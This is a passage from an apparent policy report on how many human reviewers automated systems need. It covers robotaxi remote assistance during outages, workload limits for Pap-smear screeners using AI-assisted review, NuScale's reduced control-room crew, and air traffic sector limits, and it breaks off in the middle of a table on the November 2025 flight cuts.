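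Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and Koopman thought it should have stopped the service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

The order in which assistants answered requests may have mattered as well as the number of assistants. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars are stuck in a line, advising the fifth doesn't help until the first has moved. Smith speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

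Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Like Anthropic with its coding agent, Waymo responded by letting the system do more without approval. It also told San Francisco's elected supervisors that it had given its emergency hotline staff more training and created a way to prioritize urgent problems.

Whether removing the check made Waymo's cars safer depends on how often assistants had been right to hold a car back. Suppose they had answered 2,000 requests at dark traffic signals and told the car to wait in 40 cases because a pedestrian or another car was coming. Removing the check would risk 40 dangerous crossings, unless the new software noticed the same hazards. If the assistants had approved all 2,000 requests, the check was causing delays for little benefit. Waymo's account doesn't include how often assistants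 were right to stop a car, which is essentially their catch rate.

At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and attributed the delays to the surge in requests. But its representatives would not tell the supervisors how many cars it runs for each remote operator, how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

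Two weeks before that hearing, Waymo had reported that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is roughly one assistant for every 43 cars. The figures don't show how many of the 70 were free to help San Francisco during the blackout, or how many cars were on the road.

The ratio also depends on whether it counts all employees or only those on duty. Keeping 70 people on duty day and night takes about 294 employees working 40 hours a week (70 × 168 ÷ 40), even before holidays and sick leave. That makes about ten cars per employee, compared with 43 per person on duty, and is much closer to the Goldman Sachs estimate of six. If a regulator set a ratio without specifying that it meant people on duty, it could get about a quarter of the staff it expected at any given time.

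On an ordinary day, 70 assistants may well be enough. Waymo's cars provide more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 40 a minute. Waymo doesn't publish how many requests each ride produces or how long they take, but suppose each ride produces one request that takes an assistant one minute. The 70 assistants could then handle 70 requests a minute, and with 40 arriving they would be idle more than 40% of the time.

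Suppose a blackout raises new requests to 200 a minute. The assistants still clear 70, so the queue grows by 130 every minute. After ten minutes, 1,300 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new request will wait almost 19 minutes for an answer. If new requests then fall back to 40 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 30 a minute and takes another 43 minutes to clear.

The average for that day would be 41 requests a minute instead of 40, so anyone who judged staffing by the average would see nothing wrong.

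The capacity formula from the X-ray example can be turned round to give a maximum fleet:

maximum cars = people on duty ÷ (requests per car per minute × minutes per request)

Seventy assistants could support 5,250 cars at the ordinary rate of 40 requests a minute from 3,000 cars, but only 1,050 at the blackout rate of 200 a minute. A permit based on the ordinary rate would allow five times as many cars as one based on the blackout rate. To keep all 3,000 cars moving in the blackout, the company would need 200 assistants, or software that cut requests by about two thirds.

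Robotaxi requests for human help can't wait until the next day, as routine X-rays usually can when a hospital's reviewers are overloaded. Many requests also come at once because the cars share the same roads, power grid and software. The number of reserve staff a company needs therefore depends much more on how many cars could get into trouble at the same time than on how often any one of them does.

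### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Nobody outside the companies can fill in the formula with real numbers. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox 14 questions about their remote assistance. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Without that figure, a ratio such as one to 43 could mean either that the cars rarely need help or that the staff are overworked.

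The companies were more open about who does the work. Only Waymo had assistants abroad. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, where they must hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Companies reported average one-way network delays of about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, though some gave no figure. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those overseas. Markey's office considers foreign staffing an unnecessary risk. In blackouts, though, the delay that matters is the time spent in the queue, which was minutes. A well-trained assistant overseas who answers at once is probably more useful than an American one who answers after ten minutes.

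Markey's finding about wrong advice is more worrying. Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous instructions from remote staff. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The car and the assistant were supposed to check each other, but both failed, and a fast answer would not have helped because the answer was wrong.

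Industry guidance could eventually make remote assistants' accuracy easier to compare. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (August 2026) covers how companies train, qualify and assess these assistants. But it is a recommended practice, and companies can follow it without publishing how often their assistants are wrong.

Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and was working on a bill to impose enforceable rules on remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The report had found no federal standards for this work.

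### When nobody can answer

Extra staff can't help if the cars lose contact with them. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at about the same time in Wuhan, some on elevated roads. For *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger whose 20-minute journey took nearly two hours and whose calls to customer service went unanswered. An automated message in the car gave a network problem as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central system.

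At one officer per three cars, 34 officers would have been enough to cover 100 stalled robotaxis. If Zhu is right, they would have been looking at blank screens, so the staffing ratio would not have helped. A response deadline would not have helped either, because the officers would not have received the requests.

How a car behaves while waiting for help therefore matters as much as the number of people providing it. When hail hit Beijing in September 2025, Pony.ai's cars pulled over to the side of the road on their own. An assistant spent several hours checking each car and telephoning its passengers. She found the work tense and very busy, but the waiting cars did not block traffic. Smith has argued for years that industry standards should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop, so that a car couldn't comply by halting in a busy lane where a human driver would not. Shenzhen's law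 already gives driverless cars in difficulty several options, including parking where they don't obstruct traffic, slowing down and using remote assistance.

The Chinese government suspended new permits nationwide in response to the Wuhan failure. Companies could not add cars, start new tests or expand to more cities, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The suspension also applied to companies with no connection to Wuhan. Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reported in May that Pony.ai and WeRide had nevertheless added hundreds of cars during the year and kept their expansion targets. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports that some cities later resumed issuing permits.

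A freeze on growth is easy to impose quickly, but it doesn't reduce the number of cars already on the road. California's power to cut one company's fleet in one area is better suited to a capacity problem, because it can reduce the fleet to a size the staff can handle.

### A ratio or a deadline?

Fixed ratios limit how bad a queue can get, though they look crude. If every car sends one request at the same moment and each request takes a minute to answer, the last car waits two minutes with three cars per person and 42 minutes with 43. The staff are also in place before anything goes wrong, and an inspector can count them.

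Waymo's low staffing ratio is less alarming if all its assistants can help one city. If 600 cars needed help during a power cut in one city and all 70 assistants were available, the last car would wait less than nine minutes. This works only if other cities need little help at the time, so it would not work for a software fault that stopped cars everywhere.

The main argument against a fixed ratio is that it ignores improvements in the cars. A former safety operator at Pony.ai told Wong that in 2021 he might have had to take over five or six times a day. The company's cars can now get round slow vehicles and street-cleaning trucks that once prompted a request for help. If a car needs help a tenth as often, one person can handle ten times as many cars on an ordinary day. With a fixed ratio of one person for every three cars, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty, and a company would save nothing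 on staff by improving its cars.

Waymo's safety record supports this argument. In its account of the blackout, Waymo cites more than 100 million driverless miles and a record of improving road safety, and its own analyses show that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. According to the California Assembly, companies across the industry have reported 218 injury crashes, seven of them serious, and two deaths to the federal regulator since 2021. A rule that kept most of these cars off the road for lack of assistants could well lead to more injuries if people drove themselves instead.

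But the crash record mostly measures how the cars drive while moving. The ambulance that a Waymo car held up for 40 minutes would not appear in it, because nothing collided. Waymo also had a good crash record before the blackout, and the backlog still happened. The record is a good reason to accept fewer assistants per car for everyday traffic, but it shows very little about how many the company needs in reserve for an emergency.

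A response-time rule gives companies a reason to improve. They can meet it by hiring people, building cars that need less help or running fewer cars. Response time also matters to people stuck behind a robotaxi.

Regulators have to choose which response to time. California's 30-second rule covers emergency calls, and San Francisco's dispatchers made only 31 such calls to Waymo on the day of the blackout. Suppose all 31 had come at random within two hours and taken ten minutes each. Six people on the hotline could have answered about 95% of them immediately. Waymo could then have come close to meeting the deadline while hundreds of cars were still waiting for advice. Better access for dispatchers is valuable because they know which car is blocking an ambulance, but answering them quickly doesn't show whether the company can keep its fleet moving.

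A deadline for answering the cars' own requests for help would come closer to testing oversight capacity. It would have to cover the slowest answers as well as the average, because an average can hide long delays, just as average load can hide busy periods. Someone would also have to check the answers, since otherwise the easiest way to meet the deadline would be to tell every car to go ahead.

The bigger problem is that a company can meet any deadline for months and then fail when many cars need help at once. A regulator could therefore hold a drill before it approves a larger fleet. The company's assistants would receive simulated requests from several hundred cars at once, including some where the right answer is to wait, and the regulator would record how long the slowest answers took and how many answers were wrong. The largest fleet size at which the company passed would become its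 limit. If better software later halved the number of requests, the company could repeat the drill and ask for more cars. Unlike a fixed staffing ratio, the drill would reward such improvements. It would also reveal a shortage of assistants before the shortage delayed an ambulance, which a deadline alone would not do.

The permission could also narrow during an emergency. For example, once cars had been waiting more than two minutes for an answer, the company would have to stop accepting new rides and let the current ones finish. That is a milder version of what Koopman thinks Waymo should have done. It would leave fewer taxis available in a blackout, when people still need them. One San Francisco resident told Fortune that he had called an Uber to the airport because his train station was closed. But robotaxis that can't get through junctions do little to meet that need.

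### Faults that more staff can't fix

Some crashes result from faults in the driving system that are unrelated to how many people are on duty. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV revoked the company's permit, according to the California Assembly. Small rounding errors had shut down the driving system, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. By late 2022 the DMV had restored the permit but required a safety driver in the car.

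No remote assistant could have stepped in that quickly, so a capacity rule can't replace rules about the system's own behaviour. California's new powers allow a narrower response than revoking a permit. If several of a company's cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway, for example, the DMV could keep its cars off freeways but let them continue on city streets. If the cars never requested help, the number of assistants on duty made no difference. The company should then have to show that its cars now recognise closures before the restriction is lifted, and hiring more assistants should not count. If the cars did request help and got a late or wrong answer, staffing and training would be the right things to fix. The DMV would need records of when the cars requested help to tell which happened, and the companies would not give Markey even the total number of requests.

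## Cancer-screening laboratories: a workload limit for each reviewer

Unlike robotaxi rules, which apply to companies and their fleets, US rules on cervical cancer screening limit how much each reviewer may read in a day. A supervisor must set each reviewer's limit based on their measured accuracy. Laboratories now apply these rules to reviewers who work with AI.

### A few abnormal cells among thousands

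A Pap test is a sample of cells from the cervix on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, or screener, searches the slide through a microscope for cells that are cancerous or might become so. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the machines that help with this work. Its *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* reports that a slide holds 5,000 to 100,000 cells.

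Most slides are normal. In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025), 93.5% of 1,500 consecutive cases were negative and only four had high-grade lesions, the changes most likely to become cancer. At that rate, someone who reads 80 slides a day would see a high-grade lesion about once a week. A hurried screener can easily miss the few abnormal cells on such a slide.

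If a screener misses an abnormality, nobody may notice for years. A senior specialist, usually a pathologist, checks every slide that a screener flags as abnormal, but most negative slides get no second look.

On 2 November 1987 the Wall Street Journal published Walt Bogdanich's "Lax Laboratories", which reported that overworked laboratories were missing many cervical cancers. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments the next year, and detailed rules followed in 1992. Birdsong (2012) still cited the article in a presentation asking the government's laboratory advisers for a way to change the workload limits as evidence improved.

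### The ceiling and the personal limit

The current rules are in the eCFR, the official online edition of US federal regulations. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting every laboratory where they work, and 100 slides must take at least eight hours. That allows 4.8 minutes per slide. People who spend less time at the microscope get a lower ceiling:

maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8

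A screener who spends four hours on slides and four on other duties can therefore examine 50.

Each screener also has a personal limit below this ceiling. The laboratory's technical supervisor bases it on a re-reading of at least 10% of the cases the screener called negative, which can reveal misses, and on a comparison of the screener's readings of abnormal slides with the supervisor's own. The supervisor must reassess the limit at least every six months and change it if necessary. This is very close to a capacity-linked permission, although the rule doesn't specify how far a given number of misses should lower the limit.

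The laboratory must finish re-reading the sampled cases before it reports their results, so it can correct any errors first. The sample includes some cases chosen at random and some from patients at higher risk of cervical cancer.

The laboratory also later compares serious findings with any biopsies it has. When a patient is found to have a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory re-examines any of her negative slides from the previous five years that it still has. If it finds a mistake that affects her current care, it must tell her doctor.

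### A yearly test with consequences

A separate section of the eCFR requires each screener to take a yearly test, in which they have two hours to read ten slides and must score at least 90%. Anyone who fails must take another ten-slide test within 45 days after the laboratory learns of the failure. After a second failure, the screener needs extra training, and someone must re-examine all their Pap slides until they pass a 20-slide test. After a third, they must stop reading Pap slides until they have completed 35 hours of formal education and passed another 20-slide test.

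The employer is accountable too, because a laboratory that ignores these steps can lose its permission to process Pap tests and its public insurance payments for them. This partly answers the worry that reviewer tests only shift blame to junior staff.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cytology; gynecologic examinations* requires at least three pathologists to agree unanimously on the correct answer for each test slide, and a biopsy to confirm any precancer or cancer. A correct answer earns ten points. Calling a high-grade lesion normal loses five points, so a screener who does this once can score at most 85 and fails. Calling a normal slide abnormal still earns five points, so a screener can pass with two false alarms but not three. The scoring therefore penalises the most dangerous mistake heavily without rewarding people who flag everything.

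The test is a weaker measure of how people perform at work. It allows 12 minutes per slide, two and a half times as long as the daily ceiling allows, and screeners know they are being tested. Someone could pass comfortably and still miss abnormal cells on the ninetieth slide of a busy day.

Re-reading slides from normal work avoids that problem but reveals little about rare errors. Suppose a screener reads 9,600 slides in six months, about 25 of them with high-grade lesions, and misses five. If the laboratory re-reads a random 10% of negatives, the sample has a 59% chance of containing none of the five. The second reader can also miss them. If re-reading finds about 30% of missed abnormalities, as one estimate suggests, the supervisor has only about a 14% chance of learning of even one of the five. Including higher-risk patients in the sample raises that chance, and milder abnormalities are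 common enough to give more information. But a supervisor could easily give this screener the same limit as one who missed nothing.

The pathologists Andrew Renshaw and Tarik Elsheikh, who study screening errors, have argued that the 1988 rules are not enough to judge accuracy in practice, according to CAP Today's *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy*. One of their suggestions, a form of planted error, was to add known abnormal slides to routine work.

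### When a machine chooses where to look

The 100-slide limit was set on the assumption that a person searched the whole slide. In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which picks out 22 small areas, called fields of view, for the screener to examine. The screener can report the slide as negative if all 22 look normal, but must examine the whole slide if any looks abnormal. FocalPoint, a rival system approved in 2008, selects ten fields.

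The FDA allowed up to 200 slides a day with ThinPrep and 170 with FocalPoint, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. The manufacturers' trials only weakly supported such high limits. Elsheikh (2012), in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, points out that the fastest ThinPrep screener read about 120 slides a day in an average of 4.2 hours, and that the figure of 230 a day was extrapolated from this. None of the FocalPoint screeners averaged more than five hours a day.

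Elsheikh also calculated that a reviewer screening 200 slides in eight hours in a real laboratory would have 144 seconds per slide. Handling the slide and using the computer would take 91 seconds, leaving 53 seconds to view the 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds each.

Laboratories also disagreed on how to count a slide that needed both kinds of examination. In 2010 the FDA told them to count a review of the machine's selections as half a slide and a full examination as one, so a slide that needs both counts as 1.5. A screener's total must not exceed 100 a day. If 20% of slides need a full examination, the average slide counts as 0.7 and a screener can read at most 142 a day, well below the earlier 200.

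The weights tie the limit to the work a screener does, but they also create an incentive to fully examine fewer slides. A screener who fully examines only 3% of slides can read 188 a day under the same limit.

### What happened when screeners sped up

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues followed three screeners for eight weeks in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging System* (2010). The screeners worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then for three weeks as fast as they felt was safe, and finally aimed for about 15% more. Other staff re-read all 9,667 slides.

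| | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full examination | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Missed abnormalities, as a rate | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The fall in abnormal findings was statistically significant, though the counts for the three individual screeners give a slightly smaller drop, to 8.6%. The rise in misses was not quite significant (P = 0.08). The study had no comparison group working at a steady pace, so a change in the patients could explain part of the difference.

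Interviews with the screeners make a real decline more plausible. They said they had ignored subtle signs that would normally have prompted a full examination, and two had used timers to keep up. They also said they had thought less about patients and felt guilty about it. The screeners had become faster partly by requiring stronger evidence before calling a slide abnormal. Psychologists offer the same shift as one explanation for the vigilance decrement.

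A second study, by Levi and colleagues, used the same design with FocalPoint. Three other screeners went from 77 to 114 slides a day, and the share they called abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. Elsheikh (2015) described all the main changes in both studies as significant, which overstates the first study's result for misses. The two studies covered only six screeners, but they found the same pattern in two laboratories using different machines.

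Under the FDA's 2010 weights, the screeners' usual pace was about 66 counted slides a day in the first study and 68 in the second. Their fastest pace was 83 and 79, respectively. The ThinPrep group spent 6.7 hours a day on slides, for which the legal limit is 84 counted slides, so they were still within the law when they found fewer abnormalities.

### Professional bodies asked for 70

In 2011 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology, chaired by Elsheikh, recommended that a laboratory's screeners using these machines average no more than 70 counted slides a day. It also recommended at most seven hours of screening a day, compulsory breaks, and a full examination of at least 15% of slides, or twice the share found abnormal if that was higher. The last recommendation counters the incentive to skip full examinations. Other professional societies endorsed the proposals.

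The case for 70 also drew on Renshaw and colleagues' review of earlier ThinPrep studies. Workload made no difference to accuracy below 60 slides a day. Between 60 and 103, the machine helped screeners find more high-grade lesions, but above 103 that benefit disappeared. Each slide counts as one in these figures, so they are not directly comparable with 70 counted slides.

Roberson (2012), speaking for cytotechnologists at an advisory meeting, supported a limit of 70 together with several measures of quality. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, told the same meeting that almost any lower limit would help but that "adjusting numbers alone is insufficient".

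In 2016 the FDA considered setting the weights separately for each screener. Gutierrez (2016), in *Cytology Workload Issues*, proposed starting from the median time for each type of examination and adjusting that time every few weeks based on the screener's own performance. The weights represent minutes, so a faster screener's slides would count for less and they could read more. The proposal would have restricted the range of the weights, but without a separate measure of accuracy it could still raise the limit for screeners who rushed.

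New York has a stricter ceiling of 80 Pap slides a day, which a laboratory director can raise to 96 for a screener with enough experience, proven accuracy and good test results (New York State Department of Health, *Specialty Requirements by Category*, 2026). In August 2026 the state proposed raising the ceiling to 100 for everyone and removing this exception. Screeners would still have personal limits based on performance, but good screeners would no longer need to qualify for an exception to go above 80.

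### AI-selected cells count as half a slide

The newest systems photograph the whole slide and use AI to select images of suspicious cells. The FDA counts a case reviewed this way on the Genius system as half a slide, so a screener can review up to 200 such cases a day.

The decision is based on a timing study of 12 screeners and 1,994 cases. The screeners' median review times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds, and the faster screeners were about as accurate as the slower ones. But some may be faster because they are more skilled, so the study doesn't show that one person can speed up without missing more, which the two earlier studies tested.

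The AI did help screeners and pathologists recognise serious disease in the main trial. With it, they identified 81.5% of high-grade lesions and cancers as such, compared with 74.0% with a microscope alone. They called 3.0% of high-grade lesions normal with either method.

In routine use, the main change has been that screeners review more cases. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that cases per screener per day rose from 74.5 to 94.7 at a large Texas laboratory after it introduced Genius. The share of negative results fell from 93.8% to 91.8%, which doesn't suggest that screeners were overlooking more. But the study did not measure missed lesions, and one of its authors worked for Genius's manufacturer.

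The average pathologist's workload at the same laboratory rose from 24.5 to 47.3 cases a day. When a technical supervisor examines a slide that someone else has already screened, it does not have to count towards the 100-slide ceiling. A limit on the first reviewer's workload can therefore leave the pathologist overloaded, even though the pathologist makes the final diagnosis on abnormal cases.

### Did the rules make screening more accurate?

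The workload studies support having a limit, but they don't show that the 1988 law reduced missed cancers. Showing that would require comparing error rates before and after the law, and the comparison would be hard to interpret because slide preparation improved in the 1990s. Gutierrez describes the 100-slide limit as the result of expert consensus.

Laboratories also didn't apply the rules fully. In 2010 the FDA warned that technical supervisors were not setting personal limits. Where they set none, only the legal maximum applied, so the part of the law that most resembles a permission tied to a reviewer's capacity had no effect.

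A common objection to workload limits is that managers will treat them as targets. The regulation forbids this, and the FDA repeated the warning in 2010. Elsheikh reported that some laboratories responded by giving screeners individual "expectations" instead of quotas. In the ThinPrep experiment, the researchers told screeners they had no minimum to meet, but the screeners set themselves quotas.

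A survey of 31 laboratories suggests that the objection isn't always right. When the ThinPrep ceiling was 200 slides a day, all the hospital laboratories averaged 100 or fewer, and 88% of the others averaged 120 or fewer. But large commercial laboratories, where the pressure to cut costs may be greatest, barely took part. At the Texas laboratory, 94.7 cases a day would count as only 47 slides, less than half the ceiling, if the screeners had reviewed every case with AI. A ceiling so far above normal practice is unlikely to become a target, but it does little to protect patients.

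Lower limits require more staff and money. A laboratory with 700 counted slides a day needs seven screeners at 100 each, or ten at 70. If all 700 are separate slides that people read in full, about 650 will be negative, and re-reading 10% of those takes almost another full-time screener. The number of people taking one of the main proficiency tests fell by 38% between 2005 and 2022, according to Murphy and colleagues, and the American Society of Cytopathology has said the staff shortage is at a tipping point.

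A laboratory that is short of screeners can let slides wait. Negative results at the Texas laboratory took 65 to 79 hours on average, so another day's delay would rarely harm a patient.

### What could carry over to AI review

Some of the rules need only a clock and a log, while others require someone to establish the right answer.

| Feature | Needs a right answer? | Use in AI review |
|---|---|---|
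| Daily ceiling and minimum hours | No | Suitable where tasks are similar or have weights based on time |
| One count across all employers | No | Useful for contractors who review for several companies, if they share logs |
| Lower weights for machine-assisted work | Only to check accuracy | Needs tests of the same reviewers at different speeds |
| Second reading before release | Only to settle disagreements | Suitable for reports, code and decisions that can wait |
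| Personal limit based on accuracy | Yes | Needs enough cases with established errors |
| Yearly test with staged consequences | Yes, beforehand | Suitable where experts can agree on old cases |
| Look-back after serious harm | Yes, afterwards | Needs the original output and the evidence the reviewer saw |

Hospitals could apply almost all of this to X-ray reports. The images remain available, and later scans or biopsies often show who was right. At the hospital with ten reviewers, each could have a personal limit, and the hospital's daily limit for AI drafts would be the sum of the limits for everyone on duty.

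A workload limit works only if no report leaves without a review. A laboratory cannot issue a Pap result that nobody has read, so limiting each screener's workload also limits the laboratory's output. But a coding agent's changes can reach users unread, and a growing number already do, so a cap on each reviewer's workload might just leave more code unchecked. The company would also have to block changes that nobody had reviewed.

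Tests and later failures reveal mistakes in code, so some right answers are available. In hiring, an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. The employer could still limit how many AI recommendations each recruiter handles and have a second recruiter check a sample, but this check would mostly measure whether the recruiters agree, and two recruiters with the same prejudice would agree very often.

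## Nuclear control rooms and air traffic control

A laboratory short of screeners can let slides wait, but people who run reactors or direct aircraft often can't postpone their work, so US regulators limit it in other ways. A company that wants to run reactors with an unusually small crew must first show that the crew can cope with an emergency. When too few air traffic controllers are at work, the regulator can order airlines to fly less. A capacity-linked permission needs both proof of capacity before it starts and a way to reduce activity when capacity falls.

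### A minimum crew for every control room

Before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US rules required only an operator at the controls of a running reactor and a senior operator on site or on call. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set larger minimum crews in 1983, as the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) explains. The rule is 10 CFR 50.54(m), and the eCFR gives these numbers for plants with all their reactors running:

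| Reactors | Control rooms | Senior operators | Operators | Total per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

An operator must also be at the controls of each fuelled reactor at all times.

The legal minimum number of licensed operators at a nuclear plant doesn't depend on how well the crew performs. Operators must be licensed and requalify regularly, but a plant with excellent operators still can't run with fewer of them. Plants can also come to treat the minimum as the standard. An older study, summarised in the NRC's *Issue 175*, found that every plant surveyed had set its own requirement for licensed operators at the legal minimum. The plants had no systematic way of working out how many people their site needed.

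The table assumes large conventional reactors. For other designs, the NRC says, it could require too many operators or too few.

### Three operators for twelve reactors

NuScale Power designs small reactors, called modules, that share a control room. The plant it tested had up to 12 modules of 50 megawatts each. The table doesn't cover more than two reactors in one control room, and the rule about staff at the controls would have required up to 12 operators. NuScale proposed six in 2015 and later cut this to three. NuScale (2021) published its case for three operators together with the NRC's evaluation.

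NuScale began with a task analysis, which lists everything the operators must do, how long each task takes and how much time they have for it. This helped the company decide whether it needed a shift technical advisor, an engineering post that the NRC had introduced after Three Mile Island. The analysis left the advisor with 27 tasks. Seventeen were oversight tasks that the control room supervisor already had, eight concerned the emergency plan, and two were administrative and could wait. NuScale gave the tasks to the other operators and dropped the post.

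A task analysis is only an estimate, so NuScale tested crews in a simulator that reproduced the planned control room. Two six-person crews each worked through three scenarios in 2016, and two three-person crews each worked through three new ones in 2019. For the new scenarios, a computer picked difficult tasks at random, and the designers arranged them around emergencies, faults in several modules and failures of automation. In one scenario, the reactor core was damaged whatever the crew did. In another, a fault affected every module, and the crew had to shut them down by hand.

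NuScale wrote new scenarios because staff could have read the old ones. The crews didn't see the new scenarios beforehand, and only 3 of the 20 events in them had come up in training. An observer who had not helped design the control room watched the trials, and NRC staff later reviewed video recordings.

The company measured three things:

- **Task performance.** The crews finished every task that had a time limit. In one trial they left an administrative task unfinished, because they had stopped it to deal with a fault.
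- **Workload.** Operators filled in NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task feels, scored here from 0 to 100. The averages for the three posts were 13, 18 and 21. The highest single score was 80, for a supervisor's frustration in the scenario that the crew could not win.
- **Situation awareness.** Operators answered questions about what the plant was doing and scored between 90% and 100%.

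Before these trials, the three-person crews also ran the 2016 scenarios. They met every time limit and reported about the same workload as the six-person crews had. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of crew sizes, although the crews were trained differently, and access to the old scenarios was not strictly controlled.

### Why six trials were enough for the NRC

Six trials alone could not show that failures would be rare. If three-person crews failed a third of such scenarios, they would still have about a 9% chance of passing six in a row.

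Much of the case rested on the reactor's design. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), a letter from the NRC's independent advisers, operators would not have to act for 72 hours in any accident the design is meant to withstand. Only two human actions mattered in more extreme accidents, and one person could do either from the control room. One was adding water to prevent core damage, which the crew would have about 90 minutes to do in the worst case analysed.

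The NRC therefore accepted one operator for every four reactor modules, which is fewer people per module than China's transport ministry requires per driverless taxi. The number of people a system needs depends on how soon someone must act as well as on how much harm the system could do. A taxi blocking an ambulance, for example, needs help within minutes at most.

The test was easier than real work would be in one respect, because all three operators were in the room throughout every trial, while the plan allows one of them to be elsewhere on the site. When the NRC asked about this, NuScale replied that the crew would have ample time. The NRC accepted this because the two people left in the room could perform both important actions.

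A plant may rely on the May 2021 approval only if its design still needs no operator action in the standard accidents and no more than the two simple actions in extreme ones, and keeps the displays and alarms that helped the crews. Operators may not direct refuelling, serve in the fire brigade or handle calls to outside agencies unless the plant first assesses how the change would affect their workload. NuScale was already planning 60-megawatt modules, and the NRC relied on these conditions to require a new assessment if the extra power created new tasks.

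The approval also did not license any plant. A company that wants to build one must still apply for an exemption and can use NuScale's report as evidence. The NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* lists the staffing plan among the approved reports for a newer NuScale design.

The advisory committee agreed that three operators were enough but wrote that the decision could be a "strong precedent". It recommended an extra, independent engineer during the first start-up, until operators had some experience with several modules. It also warned that crews might trust the computer interface too much and asked for drills in which the interface fails partly and confusingly, which is harder to recognize than a complete failure.

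### Part 53 makes the demonstration routine

NuScale needed an exemption for its crew size, but under Part 53, a newer set of NRC licensing rules, every applicant proposes its own crew. If a plant depends on operators to limit an accident, the applicant must show, with supporting human factors analysis, that their number and qualifications are sufficient, according to the eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*. A plant that can limit accidents without operators needs enough staff to monitor the reactors continuously, with someone always responsible. Operators at both kinds of plant must be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are working.

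The NRC approves the staffing plan together with the licence. Under the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, the plant must then keep that crew until it has permanently shut down and removed its fuel. Green's proposal for public agencies doesn't require them to keep their reviewers, so an agency could dismiss reviewers after passing its test.

Part 53 also requires that crews be able to consult someone with an engineering qualification, who may be off site and may serve several plants. Under the NRC's guidance, an answer within ten minutes is acceptable. Before one engineer covers several plants, the applicant must analyse that person's workload.

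All this requires more expertise from the regulator than a fixed table does. Anyone can count four people, but judging whether a set of scenarios was hard enough takes specialists. A regulator without them might approve whatever the applicant's consultants wrote.

### How many aircraft a controller can handle

Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, each with one controller or a small team. The controller accepts each aircraft from the neighbouring sector, gives the pilot instructions, keeps the aircraft apart from others and hands it on. All of this takes time, which limits the number of aircraft in the sector:

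maximum aircraft at once = minutes each aircraft spends in the sector ÷ controller minutes per aircraft

Suppose an aircraft takes ten minutes to cross a sector and needs 40 seconds of the controller's time. The controller could handle at most 15 aircraft at once. If a storm makes pilots ask for new routes, so that each aircraft needs a minute, the maximum falls to ten. Real thresholds have to be lower, because a controller who is busy every second has no time to deal with anything unexpected.

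In the US, software forecasts the number of aircraft in each sector and warns traffic managers when the forecast exceeds a threshold. They can then reroute flights, space them further apart or delay departures. A supervisor with enough staff can also split a busy sector between two controllers. When there are too few controllers, the supervisor has to combine sectors, which reduces the total number of aircraft that can enter them.

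An aircraft can't stop in mid-air the way a robotaxi can stop at a junction, so air traffic managers prefer to hold it before take-off. Passengers lose time at the gate, but the aircraft adds nothing to the controller's workload while it waits.

### The flight cuts of November 2025

Sector limits deal with shortages that last a few hours. The US had a longer shortage in autumn 2025, when controllers worked without pay during a 43-day government shutdown. In the sixth week of the shutdown, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 major airports.

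The FAA planned to raise the cut to 10% within a week. The order, published by the FAA (2025) in the Federal Register, covered scheduled domestic flights between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. The cut never went above 6%:

| From | Planned cut | Actual cut |
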